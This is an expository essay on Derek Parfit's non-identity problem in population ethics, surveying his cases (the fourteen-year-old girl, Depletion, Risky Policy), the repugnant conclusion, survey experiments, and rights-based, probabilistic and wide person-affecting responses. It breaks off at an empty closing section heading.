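# The non-identity problem in population ethics and longtermism

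## Parfit's argument that some choices are worse for no one

The non-identity problem is a problem in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will live and how many people there will be. Some choices create people who are worse off than others who might have existed instead, but who would never have existed if the choice had gone the other way. The problem is to explain what is wrong with such a choice. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) named the problem and gave its best-known statement in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of his book *Reasons and Persons*. It arises within single families and also for whole societies, because a large policy on energy or resources changes who will be born.

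Parfit's simplest case is a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. She is too young to give him a good start. This will have bad effects throughout his life, but his life will still be worth living, meaning good for him on the whole. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Suppose people try to talk her out of having a child now by saying she will regret it. She answers that this is her own affair, so they tell her that doing so will be worse for the child.

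If the girl had waited, her son would never have existed. The natural objection to her decision, that waiting would have given him a better childhood, is therefore false. Her decision is worse for him only if existing is worse for him than never existing, and it is not if his life is worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether bringing a person into existence can benefit that person. Parfit thought both answers defensible and made his argument work with either, since the girl benefits her son if existence can be a benefit and still does nothing worse for him if it cannot.

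A welfare level is a number that represents how well a whole life goes, and a life below zero is not worth living. Suppose the son's welfare level is 40, and the child the girl would have had later would be at 60. (The figures are illustrative, since Parfit assumed only rough comparisons between lives.) Each child either lives at the level given or never exists, so the girl's advisers are mistaken to picture one child who gets 40 but could have had 60.

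Parfit granted the objection that "her child" can mean whichever child she ends up having, and that her child, in this sense, does better if she waits. But he thought this explained nothing. He compared it with praising a general for always making his the winning side. A general could do this by winning his battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles shows military skill. Similarly, the claim about "her child" can be true without any particular child being worse off, and the familiar moral principle forbids harm to particular people.

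A year earlier, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit had imagined a variant of the case in which a fourteen-year-old knows that an illness will make her sterile within the year. She also has a child now and gives him a poor start, but she cannot have one later, and there seems to be nothing to criticise in her choice. Her child fares exactly as well as the child of the girl who could have waited. Any objection to the choice of the girl who could have waited must therefore concern the alternative she passed up, in which a different child would have had a better life.

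### How a policy changes who is born

The argument depends on the claim that the later child would be a different person. Parfit claims only that if your mother had not conceived you within a month of the time when she did, you would in fact never have existed. He specifies a month to avoid a dispute about shorter differences in timing. A difference of a few seconds would almost certainly have joined the same egg to a different sperm, and people may disagree about whether the resulting child, who would share some of your genes, would have been you. After a longer delay, the egg would be different too.

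The claim holds under rival theories of personal identity. It follows directly from the view, held by some philosophers, that a person could only have grown from the pair of cells he did grow from. Others would count the son of a different Greek couple as Plato if he had written *The Republic* and Plato's actual parents had never had children. But even they admit, as Parfit observed, that nothing like this would in fact have happened if your mother had conceived in a different month.

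The American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, called this fact the precariousness of existence. He credited Robert Adams, Thomas Schwartz and Parfit with independently discovering the argument that rests on it. The conclusion of the version Kavka examined is that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of future generations, beyond at most the next few.

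Parfit extended the argument from one family to whole generations. In 1974 a miners' strike in Britain caused television to close down an hour early, and Parfit thought this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. A policy that alters the standard of living has a much larger effect, because it changes whom some people marry and when other couples conceive. The children born as a result are different people, and they go on to have children of their own, so the share of the population that owes its existence to the policy keeps growing. Parfit thought we could plausibly assume that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born if the community had chosen differently. To make this easier to believe, he asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways had never been invented.

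In Parfit's Nuclear Technician case, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. If he had checked the tank, the same people would have been born and would have escaped the catastrophe. He is not excused by the fact that they did not yet exist when he neglected his job. Likewise, someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, has harmed that child in the ordinary sense.

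In the Risky Policy case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. One carries risks after that but allows a somewhat higher standard of living until then. The community chooses it, and a similar catastrophe later kills and injures thousands. By then the choice has affected marriages and conceptions for two hundred years, so none of the victims would have existed under the safe policy. Their lives are well worth living, even with the catastrophe. So unlike the technician's neglect, which is worse for thousands of people, the community's choice is worse for no one who ever lives.

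Parfit considered a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and, because of this, escapes conscription and death in a war that breaks out a year later. The driver is certainly to blame, which may seem to show that we can blame people for injuries whether or not the victims end up worse off. But the driver could foresee only that he might injure someone, and it was luck that the injury saved the victim's life. A community that understands the point about identity, however, knows beforehand that its choice will not be worse for the people who suffer from it.

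In Depletion, the case that later writers discuss most, a community must either deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under Conservation. It will then be much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find alternatives to the depleted resources. The people living at that lower level will still have lives worth living, and they would not have existed under Conservation, so depletion is worse for none of them. Parfit nevertheless found it very implausible that so great a fall in the quality of life provides no moral reason against depletion, and he reported that most people who consider such cases agree.

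### Three claims that cannot all be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* (2009) presents the difficulty as a clash between three intuitions, roughly these:

1. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist.
2. An act that gives a person a life worth living, when that person could not have existed otherwise, is not bad for that person.
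3. Some acts of this kind are wrong, even though they are not bad for anyone else either.

"Bad for" here normally means "leaves worse off". Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three.

The idea that a wrong needs a victim also influences the law. Suppose a doctor carelessly fails to tell a couple about a genetic test, and they have a child with a serious disorder whom they would otherwise not have conceived. A negligence claimant must show harm, but without the negligence this child would not exist. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have felt forced to deny the child's claim.

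Most philosophers have responded by giving up the idea that a wrong must be bad for someone. Parfit instead compares how well people live in each outcome, whoever they are, and other writers look for the wrong in the motives or character of the person who chooses. Some philosophers still hold that a wrong must have a victim. They argue that an act can harm someone or violate their rights without leaving them worse off, even if they owe it a life worth living. A few, including the American philosopher David Boonin, accept that the choices are not wrong.

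Parfit distinguished three kinds of choice, and what an answer has to cover depends on the kind. In a same-people choice, exactly the same people will ever live whatever we do. The technician's choice is one, and most moral thinking is about choices like it. In a same-number choice, equally many people live in either outcome, but they are not the same people, as when the girl has one child now or another child later. A different-number choice affects how many people ever live. Same-number choices are much less puzzling than different-number choices because nobody has to decide what an extra life is worth. But Parfit pointed out that they are uncommon, because a policy that alters who is born will seldom leave the total exactly the same. Treating Depletion as a same-number choice is therefore a simplification, and a full solution has to work without it.

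### Roberts's objection from probability

Melinda Roberts, a philosopher at The College of New Jersey, thinks that in many of these cases the argument already fails at the claim that no one is worse off. Roberts (2007), in *The Non-identity Fallacy*, applied this objection to cases such as Depletion, where the argument relies on how unlikely any particular person's existence is. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, applied it to Boonin's version of the Risky Policy, in which leaking waste painlessly kills tens of thousands of people at age forty.

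One of them, Polly, would never have existed if the society had chosen the safe policy. Roberts accepts this but denies that it settles whether the risky policy harms Polly. No law of physics makes Polly's existence depend on toxic waste. The society could have adopted the safe policy and, through a long run of coincidences, Polly could still have been conceived. In that possible future she lives past forty. On her view, whether the policy harms Polly depends on what the agents could have done for her. Similarly, a doctor might give a patient an inferior drug that leaves her alive but in poor health, when he could have given her one that restored her to full health. He could not defend this by saying that he would otherwise have walked out in annoyance and let her die.

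Roberts rejects the natural answer that a safe policy with Polly in it was so improbable that we can ignore it. She argues that, on the information the agents had just before the choice, Polly's chance of existing under the risky policy was practically nil as well, because centuries of meetings and conceptions had to happen in exactly one way. Polly's existence seems more likely under the risky policy only because we have been told that she did come to exist. The usual reasoning compares the two options wrongly, because it sets a fact learned afterwards (she exists) against an estimate made beforehand (she probably would not exist under the safe policy).

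If we estimate Polly's chance of existing before the choice is made, it is about the same under either policy. Suppose that chance is one in a trillion, and that her life would have a welfare of 40 under the risky policy and 60 under the safe one. Counting non-existence as zero, her expected welfare is 40 trillionths of a point under the risky policy and 60 trillionths under the safe one. The risky policy therefore lowers her prospects, so one can condemn it and still hold that every wrong must be bad for someone.

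The complaint about mixing the two standpoints seems right, but it is less clear how much it achieves. Polly's expected loss is 20 trillionths of a point, far too little to account for what seems wrong with the policy. Her loss is 20 points compared with the future in which she exists and the waste does not leak, but nobody could have steered towards that future. Adding up the tiny losses of everyone who might have existed would give a large total. However, nearly all of those people never exist, and the sum is hard to distinguish from a comparison of how well people live under each policy, whoever they are. The argument also needs each possible person to have roughly the same chance of existing under either policy. If the risky policy led to twice as many people, and so doubled each possible person's chance of existing, Polly's expected welfare would be higher under it (80 trillionths of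 a point against 60).

The argument does not apply to some cases. Boonin describes a woman, Wilma, who has a condition that causes her daughter Pebbles to be born incurably blind. Wilma could have cured her condition by taking pills for two months and then conceived a sighted child, but that child would have been someone else. Nothing Wilma could do, even with luck, would give Pebbles sight, so Pebbles loses no better prospect. Roberts concedes the point and concludes that Wilma does nothing wrong. She takes a similar view of a version of Risky Policy in which Polly's conception physically requires the toxic waste. The policy would then resemble a fertility treatment with a bad side effect, and it is not clear to her that choosing it would be wrong.

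The case of the fourteen-year-old girl is harder to dismiss. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it does not rest on probabilities, because the egg she produces at fourteen is not the egg she will produce years later. Freezing eggs or embryos has since made it possible in theory for her to have the same child later, but according to an earlier version of the entry, the change of method would very probably have produced a different child anyway. Most people who consider her case still believe, as Parfit did, that it would have been better if she had waited. They need a reason that does not depend on her choice being worse for her son.

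## Comparing outcomes regardless of who lives in them

The fourteen-year-old's son, with a welfare level of 40, is worse off than the child she would have had later, with a level of 60, and Parfit proposed that this is enough to make the outcome worse. He called his principle for same-number choices Q: if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

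Q is impersonal, meaning it ranks outcomes by how well lives go, regardless of whose lives they are. "Worse" here describes the outcome, not the girl's character or her act. Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, in this sense, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened. If Q is true, the girl has a moral reason to wait, though she may have to weigh it against other considerations.

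The principle has a consequence that sounds harsh. If in 1990 it would be better for the girl to wait, then in 2020 it is true that it would have been better if she had waited and someone else had lived instead of her grown-up son. Parfit thought he could accept this even if he were the son. It does not mean that the son's life is bad, or that he should regret his mother's choice. Nor is his mother irrational if she loves him and has no regrets.

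### The two medical programmes

Someone can accept Q and still think the girl would have done something worse if she had deprived one particular child of 20 points. Parfit devised a case to test this. Two rare conditions in women give their children the same handicap, which is not trivial but leaves life clearly worth living. Condition J affects women who are already pregnant, and a simple treatment protects the child. Condition K affects women when they conceive. It has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid the handicap only by waiting to conceive, and she then has a different child.

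There is money either to test pregnant women for condition J or to test women for condition K before they try to conceive. Without testing, 2,000 children a year would have the handicap these conditions cause, and either programme would halve that number. If we cancel pregnancy testing, 1,000 children a year will have a handicap that treatment would have spared them. If we cancel preconception testing, just as many children will have it, but the programme would not have helped any of them, because their parents would have had other children instead.

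Parfit removed the other differences between the two programmes. Neither can start for a year, so none of the children has been conceived yet and the comparison doesn't depend on the moral status of a foetus. The effects on parents are equivalent. The children who miss a cure never find out that they missed it, so knowing this cannot make their handicap harder to bear.

Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He first asked whether a handicap is worse if, unknown to the person who has it, someone could have cured it. He argued that it is not, because the person is no worse off than someone whose handicap is incurable. He then asked whether the children affected by J have a stronger claim to help. He thought not, because the children affected by K would have an equal claim if we could cure them, and the first group are merely luckier. Only the number of cases then matters, so he would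 choose preconception testing if it prevented a few more. He called this the No-Difference View, according to which it makes no difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people. He took the same view of Depletion.

A critic can attack the step about luck. Suppose the handicap lowers a life from 60 to 40. If we cancel both programmes, a child affected by J loses 20 points and a child affected by K loses nothing, even though both end up at 40. If a claim to treatment rests on what the treatment would do for you, only the first child has one, because there is no cure for the second child's handicap. If there were, the second child would have an equal claim.

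The moral weight of preconception testing depends on whether effects on particular people are all that matters. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) distinguish two views. On the strict view, preconception testing benefits no one and so has no moral weight. On the other, which they find in the work of the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, both programmes do good, but benefits to particular people count for more. If those benefits count one and a half times as much, preconception testing has to prevent more than 1,500 cases to outweigh the 1,000 prevented by the other programme.

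McMahan's position is compatible with Q and can explain why the girl should wait. So the medical programmes support a stronger claim than the girl's case requires, but they support it less securely. When Parfit first described them in 1983, he conceded that no familiar principle would settle the disagreement. In the book he reported only that he knew more people who agreed with him than who disagreed.

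### What surveys have found

In the 1983 paper, Parfit worried that some readers would conclude that the distant effects of policies matter less, and he admitted that he would be tempted to suppress the argument. Researchers have since studied whether the public reasons this way.

The Zika virus can damage the brain of a foetus, so the epidemic produced a real choice much like Parfit's. Mosquito repellent protects a child whom the mother would have had anyway, while contraception lets her delay pregnancy and have a different child at lower risk. Doolabh and colleagues asked people which of the two they would fund. They recruited through an advertisement on *Aeon* magazine's website and received 763 complete responses, half from people with graduate degrees. At first 52% preferred repellent and 37% contraception. Explaining the non-identity problem moved the average answer 0.14 points towards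 repellent on a seven-point scale.

Respondents then gave their reasons, and 135 mentioned non-identity. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced their choice, 5 said it had influenced it somewhat, and 14 said it had determined their choice. Doolabh and colleagues classed the 116 as holding the No-Difference View. They are only 15% of the sample, though, and many respondents were answering a different question from Parfit's. The most common reason for preferring repellent was that contraception limits reproductive freedom, and some people chose the option they thought more effective, although the survey had described the two as equally effective.

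The same respondents mostly agreed that Depletion would be wrong, with an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They were divided about the fourteen-year-old girl, with an average of 4.05. But 81% seemed to think that Depletion harms the people who live later. People who believe this agree with Parfit that Depletion is wrong, but they don't hold the view he used to reach that conclusion.

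Kopec and Bruner (2022), in *No Harm Done?*, studied behaviour instead. They used the dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger. Their variant had eleven strangers, one for each possible gift from nothing to a dollar in ten-cent steps. Whoever received ten cents would have received nothing under any other choice, and the strangers the giver did not select never learned about the game. With about 177 givers in each version, the average gift fell from 24 cents in the ordinary game to 15.5 cents in the variant, and the share who kept the whole dollar rose from 32% to 45%. This suggests that people feel freer to be selfish when their choice also determines whom it affects.

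A larger experiment did not reproduce the result. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, suspected that having eleven possible recipients might alone make people less generous. They added a version in which chance picks one of eleven strangers after the giver has decided, and 823 people in the United States played all three versions in random order. The amounts people gave in their first decisions did not differ significantly between versions. Across all decisions, people gave 1.4 cents less in Kopec and Bruner's version than in the ordinary game, but they also gave 1.1 cents less when chance picked the recipient. About two thirds gave the same amount every time, while 12% gave less when their own choice selected the recipient than when chance did.

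Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota read this as evidence that most people hold the No-Difference View. The result removes much of the reason to think they reject it. But every stranger in the game already exists, and what people gave did not predict their views on depleting resources. None of the three studies included a question about the medical programmes themselves.

### When the numbers differ

Q does not apply when one outcome contains more people than the other, and almost any large policy will change how many people live. To extend Q to these cases, we have to decide what an additional life is worth. Parfit imagined a couple who could have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and the couple expect that having him would be neither better nor worse for them or for anyone else. Parfit asked whether it would be better if this child lived.

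People who answer yes may be drawn to the total view, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. Those who answer no often appeal to the average view, on which the best outcome has the highest welfare per person. If the number of people is fixed, the total is the average multiplied by that number, so the two views always rank outcomes the same way. Both imply Q, and we cannot use same-number cases to decide which view is right.

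They rank the outcomes differently in a choice between 10 billion people at welfare 80 and 1,000 billion people at welfare 1. The table also gives the results for a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each person's welfare before taking the total.

| View | 10 billion people at 80 | 1,000 billion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average | 80 | 1 |
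| Critical level of 5 | 750 billion | −4,000 billion |

On the total view, the second population is better. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He asked readers to picture those lives as drab throughout, each with very little happiness. He compared the larger population to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together might hold the most milk. He found the conclusion very hard to accept, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers still do.

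The average view avoids it, but only by making the value of a life depend on how well unconnected people live. Suppose that 10 billion people have a welfare level of 80, and another 10 billion have a level of 70 on a continent that the first group never discovers. The average is 75, so on this view it would be better if the second continent were empty, even though its inhabitants have excellent lives and affect nobody else. A couple deciding whether to have a child would also need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because a higher past average makes the child more likely to lower the overall average. Parfit thought it obvious that Egyptology could not be relevant to their decision.

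Excluding past people from the average does not remove the difficulty. Parfit imagined a future in which every nation flourishes and the French do best. In an alternative future, a disease sterilises everyone except the French, who end up slightly worse off than they would have been. The average wellbeing of present and future people is higher in the second future, because billions of people whose lives would have been good, but less good than those of the French, never exist.

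His clearest objection is a case he called Hell Three. Most people's lives are much worse than nothing, and the tyrants who torment them truthfully promise that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less than their parents. If 1,000 people live at −100 and have 100 children at −90, the average rises to about −99. The average view therefore implies that these people should have the children, even though the children's lives will also be much worse than nothing.

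A critical level is meant to block the repugnant conclusion while still adding up welfare across lives. The idea, as Parfit (2016) described it, is that a life has to be better than barely worth living before it makes the world better. In the table, this gives the answer most people want. But a life at welfare 1, which is good for the person who lives it, counts as −4. Adding 1,000 such people counts as −4,000, whereas adding 10 people in torment at −100 counts as −1,050 (10 times −105), so the view ranks adding the tormented people as better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. The average view can lead to it too, since many modestly good lives can lower an average more than a few terrible ones.

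One could instead give lives between 0 and 5 a value of zero, so that adding them never makes things worse. Parfit considered a view of this kind and found a different problem. If ten billion people live at 4 and one person lives at −1, the good lives add nothing and the bad one counts in full, so on this view it would be better if none of these people existed.

### Theory X

Perhaps, then, a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant at all. Others, including Stéphane Zuber and colleagues in 2021, reply that nearly every credible theory implies some form of it. With a critical level of 5, for instance, 1,000 billion people at welfare 6 are better than 10 billion at 80, by 1,000 billion points to 750 billion. Even the average view implies a version of it. If 1,000 billion people already live at −10, adding 10 billion people at 80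 raises the average to about −9.1, while adding 1,000 billion people at 1 raises it to −4.5.

This reply weakens the case against the total view in particular, though some versions of the repugnant conclusion are easier to accept than others. Lives at 6 are better than lives at 1, and someone might set the critical level at 20. Raising the level makes the repugnant conclusion less troubling, but it also means that more good lives count as bad additions, which makes the sadistic conclusion harder to accept.

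Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox also leads to the repugnant conclusion, but does not begin by adding up welfare. In one version, 10 billion people start at a welfare level of 80. The first step raises them all to 81 and adds 10 billion others at 40, in a place so remote that neither group knows of the other. This seems better, since everyone in the first group gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second step brings all 20 billion to 64. Each person in the first group loses 17 points and each person in the second gains 24, so both equality and total welfare increase. If each step is an improvement, 20 billion people at 64 are better than 10 billion at 80. Repeating the steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject a step that looks harmless or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to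 the next.

Parfit used the name Theory X for an account of beneficence that would imply Q, solve the non-identity problem when numbers differ, avoid the repugnant conclusion, and resolve the paradox, without implying anything as bad elsewhere. He did not find it. At the end of the book he recalled the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's remark that the first word of Sidgwick's own book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure", and said that his discussion of future people could have ended on the same word. He believed that others could succeed if they tried.

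Some later writers count other values besides total welfare. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for example, includes equality and human flourishing, which might explain why a smaller population with excellent lives is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such theories do not yet specify how to balance these values, so nobody can work out what they imply in the hard cases. In 2017 Parfit returned to the idea that outcomes are better when they benefit people more, but he did not think this principle alone was Theory X.

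## Rights-based and person-affecting answers

On impersonal principles, a choice is wrong because someone better off could have existed instead. In some cases, though, the wrong seems to lie in what parents do to the child they have. Kavka imagined a couple who sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave to a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have had a different child or none, so they have not left this child worse off. Kavka called their conduct outrageous, and it would be odd to say that it is outrageous because they could have had a happier child.

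### The right not to be born a slave

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that you can violate someone's right without leaving them worse off. In an example he discussed, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it was still unfair and violated his right not to face discrimination. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be born a slave, the couple violate their child's right even though the child had no better life available.

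The airline case shows that a violation can turn out well for the victim. But nobody foresaw the crash, whereas the couple know before they sign that refusing the contract would do nothing for this particular child. Parfit's objection starts from this difference. If the child will be glad to exist, we can tell in advance that he would waive the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient who urgently needs heart surgery. We assume that the patient would have consented.

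The philosopher David Velleman replies that a person can be glad to be alive without giving up a claim to decent circumstances. He thinks that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances and that a fourteen-year-old mother does not provide them. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect, because the surgeon operates for the patient's sake, while the couple conceive for money.

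A second case is harder for the rights-based answer. Suppose the couple are themselves slaves, cannot escape, and know that any child of theirs will be born a slave. If bringing a child into slavery violates the child's right, they violate it too, yet it is hard to believe they do wrong by having a child. One response is to appeal to exploitation instead of rights, since the first couple profit unfairly from their child and the enslaved couple do not. This also weakens the point about waiving, because a person can consent to an arrangement that still exploits him. But the explanation does not extend easily to Depletion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, depletion might still seem wrong even if the people who chose it gained nothing and new technology left later generations better off than they were.

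Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, argued against answers of this kind with a comparison like the one between the girl who could wait and the girl who could not. Any child Sarah has will have a disease that causes no symptoms until it kills at forty, and most people think it is still permissible for her to have a child. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Clare doesn't wait. She treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Sarah violates no right and does no wrongful harm, neither does Clare.

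The argument has little bearing on the slave child case, because the couple who sell their child treat him differently from the couple who cannot free theirs. Rights and exploitation may well explain that case, but the cases of Clare and the fourteen-year-old girl need a different explanation.

### Harm and contractualism

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman denies that harming someone requires leaving them worse off. She thinks it is enough to cause a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or early death. Clare therefore harms her child, but Sarah also harms hers. Harman answers that harm is harder to justify when an alternative would provide similar benefits without similar harm, and only Clare has such an alternative. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen objects that having such an alternative does not generally make an act wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients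 may save the one whose recovery will be painful, even though the other would recover painlessly. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, replies that both patients already exist and have a claim to be saved, while no possible child has a claim to be created. This reply seems fair, but it means that Harman's explanation relies partly on a child who never exists, as Parfit said any explanation must.

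T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A child with a good life seems to have little ground for rejecting a principle that led to her existence. Rahul Kumar, also a contractualist, considers Wilma, who has a blind child, Pebbles, instead of waiting to conceive. He assigns the claim against Wilma to "Wilma's child", meaning whichever child she ends up having. On his view, this child has a right that Wilma give its vital interests proper weight when she decides, which she fails to do. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, asks who holds the right. If Pebbles holds it, Wilma respected it, because she made things as good for Pebbles as she could. If the role of being Wilma's child holds it, the problem is that a role has no interests and cannot hold rights. Kumar could say that Pebbles has a right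 concerning how Wilma fills the role, but Boonin finds this arbitrary. A stranger who reads someone else's emails does not violate your right that she not read yours.

### Boonin's view that the choice is not wrong

In his 2014 book, Boonin rejected these and other solutions and concluded that Wilma does nothing wrong. He accepts that things go worse if she has Pebbles but denies that she has an obligation to prevent it.

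Mogensen presents one of Boonin's arguments using the example of Hiroko, a woman with an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers welfare, and invites readers who doubt this to substitute another condition. Most people think Hiroko ought to wait.

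Now suppose that Hiroko can have a blind child or no child. It seems permissible for her to have the child. If she can instead have a sighted child or no child, it seems permissible for her to remain childless. She may therefore choose a blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted child. This makes it puzzling that it is impermissible for her to choose a blind child over a sighted one.

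The natural reply is that permissibility does not carry across comparisons in this way. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save someone's life at great risk to yourself. You may also play video games all afternoon instead of taking that risk. But you may not break your lunch promise just to play video games. Mogensen accepts this and claims only that the argument shifts the burden of proof. In the lunch case we can explain the pattern, because saving a life is important enough to justify breaking a promise, but the danger makes the rescue optional. Someone who thinks Hiroko must wait owes a similar explanation.

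He considers the suggestion that a ban on having a blind child would be too demanding when the only alternative is childlessness. But it still seems that Hiroko may have the blind child even if she would be equally happy without children, devoting herself to some other project. Saying that a sighted child would make the outcome better does not help either, because having a sighted child rather than none would plausibly make the outcome better too, and she does not have to do that.

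Boonin compared Wilma with a rich person who declines to give a small sum that would save a distant child. Most people think that the gift would make things better but that withholding it is not wrong. Parfit replied that this case raises the question of how much morality can demand of us, and that we should instead consider choices in which the better act requires no sacrifice. To answer Boonin, he proposed the principle that it is wrong to make things go much worse if you have an alternative that is worse for nobody, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw.

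His principle condemns Wilma, but it may not leave Hiroko free to remain childless. If she would be equally happy either way, and an additional good life makes the outcome much better, the principle seems to require her to have the sighted child. To avoid this, one has to deny that the additional life makes the outcome much better or find some flaw in having the child.

Boonin restricts his conclusion to lives worth living. Risberg (2022) argues in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's premises do not allow this restriction. On those premises, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off, and a harmless act is never wrong.

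Suppose Wilma can either have Dora, who will suffer greatly all her life, or take pills for two months and then have a healthy son, Rocks. She has Dora. If Wilma had taken the pills, Dora would not have existed, so she would have had no welfare level, not even zero. A terrible welfare level is not lower than no level, so Wilma has not made Dora worse off. The premises therefore imply that creating Dora was permissible, which hardly anyone could accept.

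Boonin could count non-existence as a welfare level of zero, which would make Dora worse off for existing. But then Rocks would also have a level of zero in the original case, where Wilma has Pebbles instead. He would have been better off if Wilma had waited, so she seems to harm him, and Boonin can no longer say that her choice harms nobody.

Boonin, who reviewed Risberg's article for the journal, suggested a different repair, on which an act also harms someone if it gives them a life not worth living that they would not otherwise have had. Risberg answers with a version of the case in which Wilma, had she not conceived Dora at once, would have conceived her an hour later with the same disease. Dora would have had an equally miserable life anyway, so creating her still counts as harmless. Dropping the words "that they would not otherwise have had" would avoid this, but the definition would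 then use a comparison for good lives and not for bad ones, and Risberg sees no independent reason to combine the two approaches.

Boonin can probably accept an untidy definition if the alternative is to permit Dora's creation. But the repair creates a problem for him. If suffering counts, without any comparison, against creating a person, we can ask why the suffering in a life worth living should not count as well.

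### Existence as a benefit

Dora's case illustrates one half of the asymmetry. Under the asymmetry, it is wrong to create a person who would be miserable, because of her misery, but there is no duty to create a person just because she would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the second half by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A narrow person-affecting view, which permits creating a worse-off person in place of a different, better-off one, fits this second half well. A wide person-affecting view counts such a replacement as objectionable but still explains good and bad outcomes by what is good or bad for people.

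Parfit defended a wide view in the unfinished paper that he submitted the day before he died. He now thought it had been a mistake to rely on impersonal principles such as Q. He argued instead that a life can be good or bad for the person who lives it without being better or worse for her than never existing. If Sam will suffer for fifty years, causing him to exist is bad for him, even though he would otherwise never have existed. Parfit argued that existence can be a benefit in the same way. He thought it implausible that harms consist in how a life goes while benefits consist only in a comparison with never existing. At most, he thought, reasons not to harm people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

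According to Parfit's Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, whether or not the same people exist in both. Clare's choice benefits her child, who gets forty years of life. But it makes things go worse because she could instead have had a different child who would have lived for eighty.

Parfit also used the principle against views, such as McMahan's, that give extra weight to benefits for people who would exist anyway. The table shows how long three people would live in three possible outcomes.

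| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 years | 80 years | never exists |
| B | 80 years | never exists | 60 years |
| C | never exists | 60 years | 80 years |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he lives longer in B. If his gain counts for more than the difference between Dick's life and Harry's, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry lives longer in C, and A is better than C because Dick lives longer in A. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others. On the Wide Principle, all three are equally good, since each gives one person eighty years and another sixty.

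Parfit proposed the Wide Dual Principle for choices that affect how many people live. It holds that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Suppose the choice is between a million people at a welfare level of 1,000 and 100 billion people at level 1. The larger population receives a hundred times as much benefit in total, but each person in it receives a thousand times less. Parfit thought that the difference in benefit per person mattered more, so that the smaller population was better and the principle did not by itself lead to the repugnant conclusion.

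He did not say how to weigh the two parts in general. He found it harder to choose between a population at level 100 and one twice as large at level 75, where the total is 50% higher but each person has 25% less. He also conceded that more complicated arguments might still lead to the repugnant conclusion.

Parfit left aside outcomes in which some people are better off than others. The obvious way to extend "benefits each person more" to these outcomes is to compare averages, but this brings back part of the problem with the average view. In Hell Three, tormented people can have slightly less tormented children, and comparing averages implies that having them would be an improvement in one respect. This is strange, though the problem is milder than before because the increase in total suffering would count against having them.

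Risberg doubts that wide views are person-affecting, because they allow an outcome to be worse without being worse for anyone. In same-number choices like Clare's, Parfit's Wide Principle gives the same verdict as Q. It also explains why the outcome is worse, which people who dislike impersonal principles may want, but it is incompatible with the idea that a bad outcome must be bad for someone.

Parfit's view also gives up part of the asymmetry. If existence is a benefit, creating additional happy people makes the outcome better in one way. We may still have no duty to create them, since Parfit distinguished the goodness of outcomes from the rightness of acts and thought we might defensibly favour people who already exist. But anyone who believes that the happiness a person would have gives us no reason at all to create them cannot accept his view.

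### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

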